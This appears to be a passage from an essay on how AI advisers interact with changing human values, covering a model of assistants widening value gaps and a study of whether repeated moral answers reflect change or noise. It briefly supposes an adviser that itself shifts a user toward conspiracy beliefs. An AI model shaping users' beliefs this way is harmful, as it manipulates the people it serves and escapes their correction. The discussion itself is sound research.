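The gap is the distance between a person's values and the values that would currently serve them best. α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is the fraction of its picture that it updates at each step. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the assistant triples the gap. If λ rises to 0.5, the gap is only 40% larger than without an assistant. Faster updating therefore reduces the harm a lot, but in this model the assistant always widens the gap because it can't draw people's attention to anything new.

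People in the model also keep using an assistant that matches their values after both have become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed alignment can lock values in, and that a more adaptive one reduces this risk. But the values that "serve people best" in the model are those that suit the surrounding society. An abolitionist in a slave society would count as badly adapted, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary.

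### Asking people what they want now

An adviser could ask people what they want now. A route app, for example, can offer a fast road and a quiet one, and a traveller who has come to prefer quiet will choose the quiet road. Asking works well for many everyday changes in goals and doesn't require the adviser to predict moral progress.

When people answer a hard question differently the second time, it can be difficult to tell whether they have changed their minds or are just being inconsistent. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the questions came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was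 difficult. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

Suppose someone's view never changes, but they give the opposite answer 15% of the time through inattention. If an adviser asks them once this year and once next year, they will seem to have changed their mind 26% of the time. If it asks three times each year and takes the majority answer, this falls to 11%. Repeating questions therefore filters out many of these errors, but it takes up people's time and doesn't reveal why a real change occurred. If the adviser caused the change, asking again won't help, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will say that he wants more of them.

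The questions can also leave out the answer a person wants to give. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose between two patients, so anyone who had come to believe that a lottery should decide could not say so. Also, usually only an adviser's own users answer its questions. In 1780 those users would have been the planters, and asking them more often would not have added the views of the people they enslaved.
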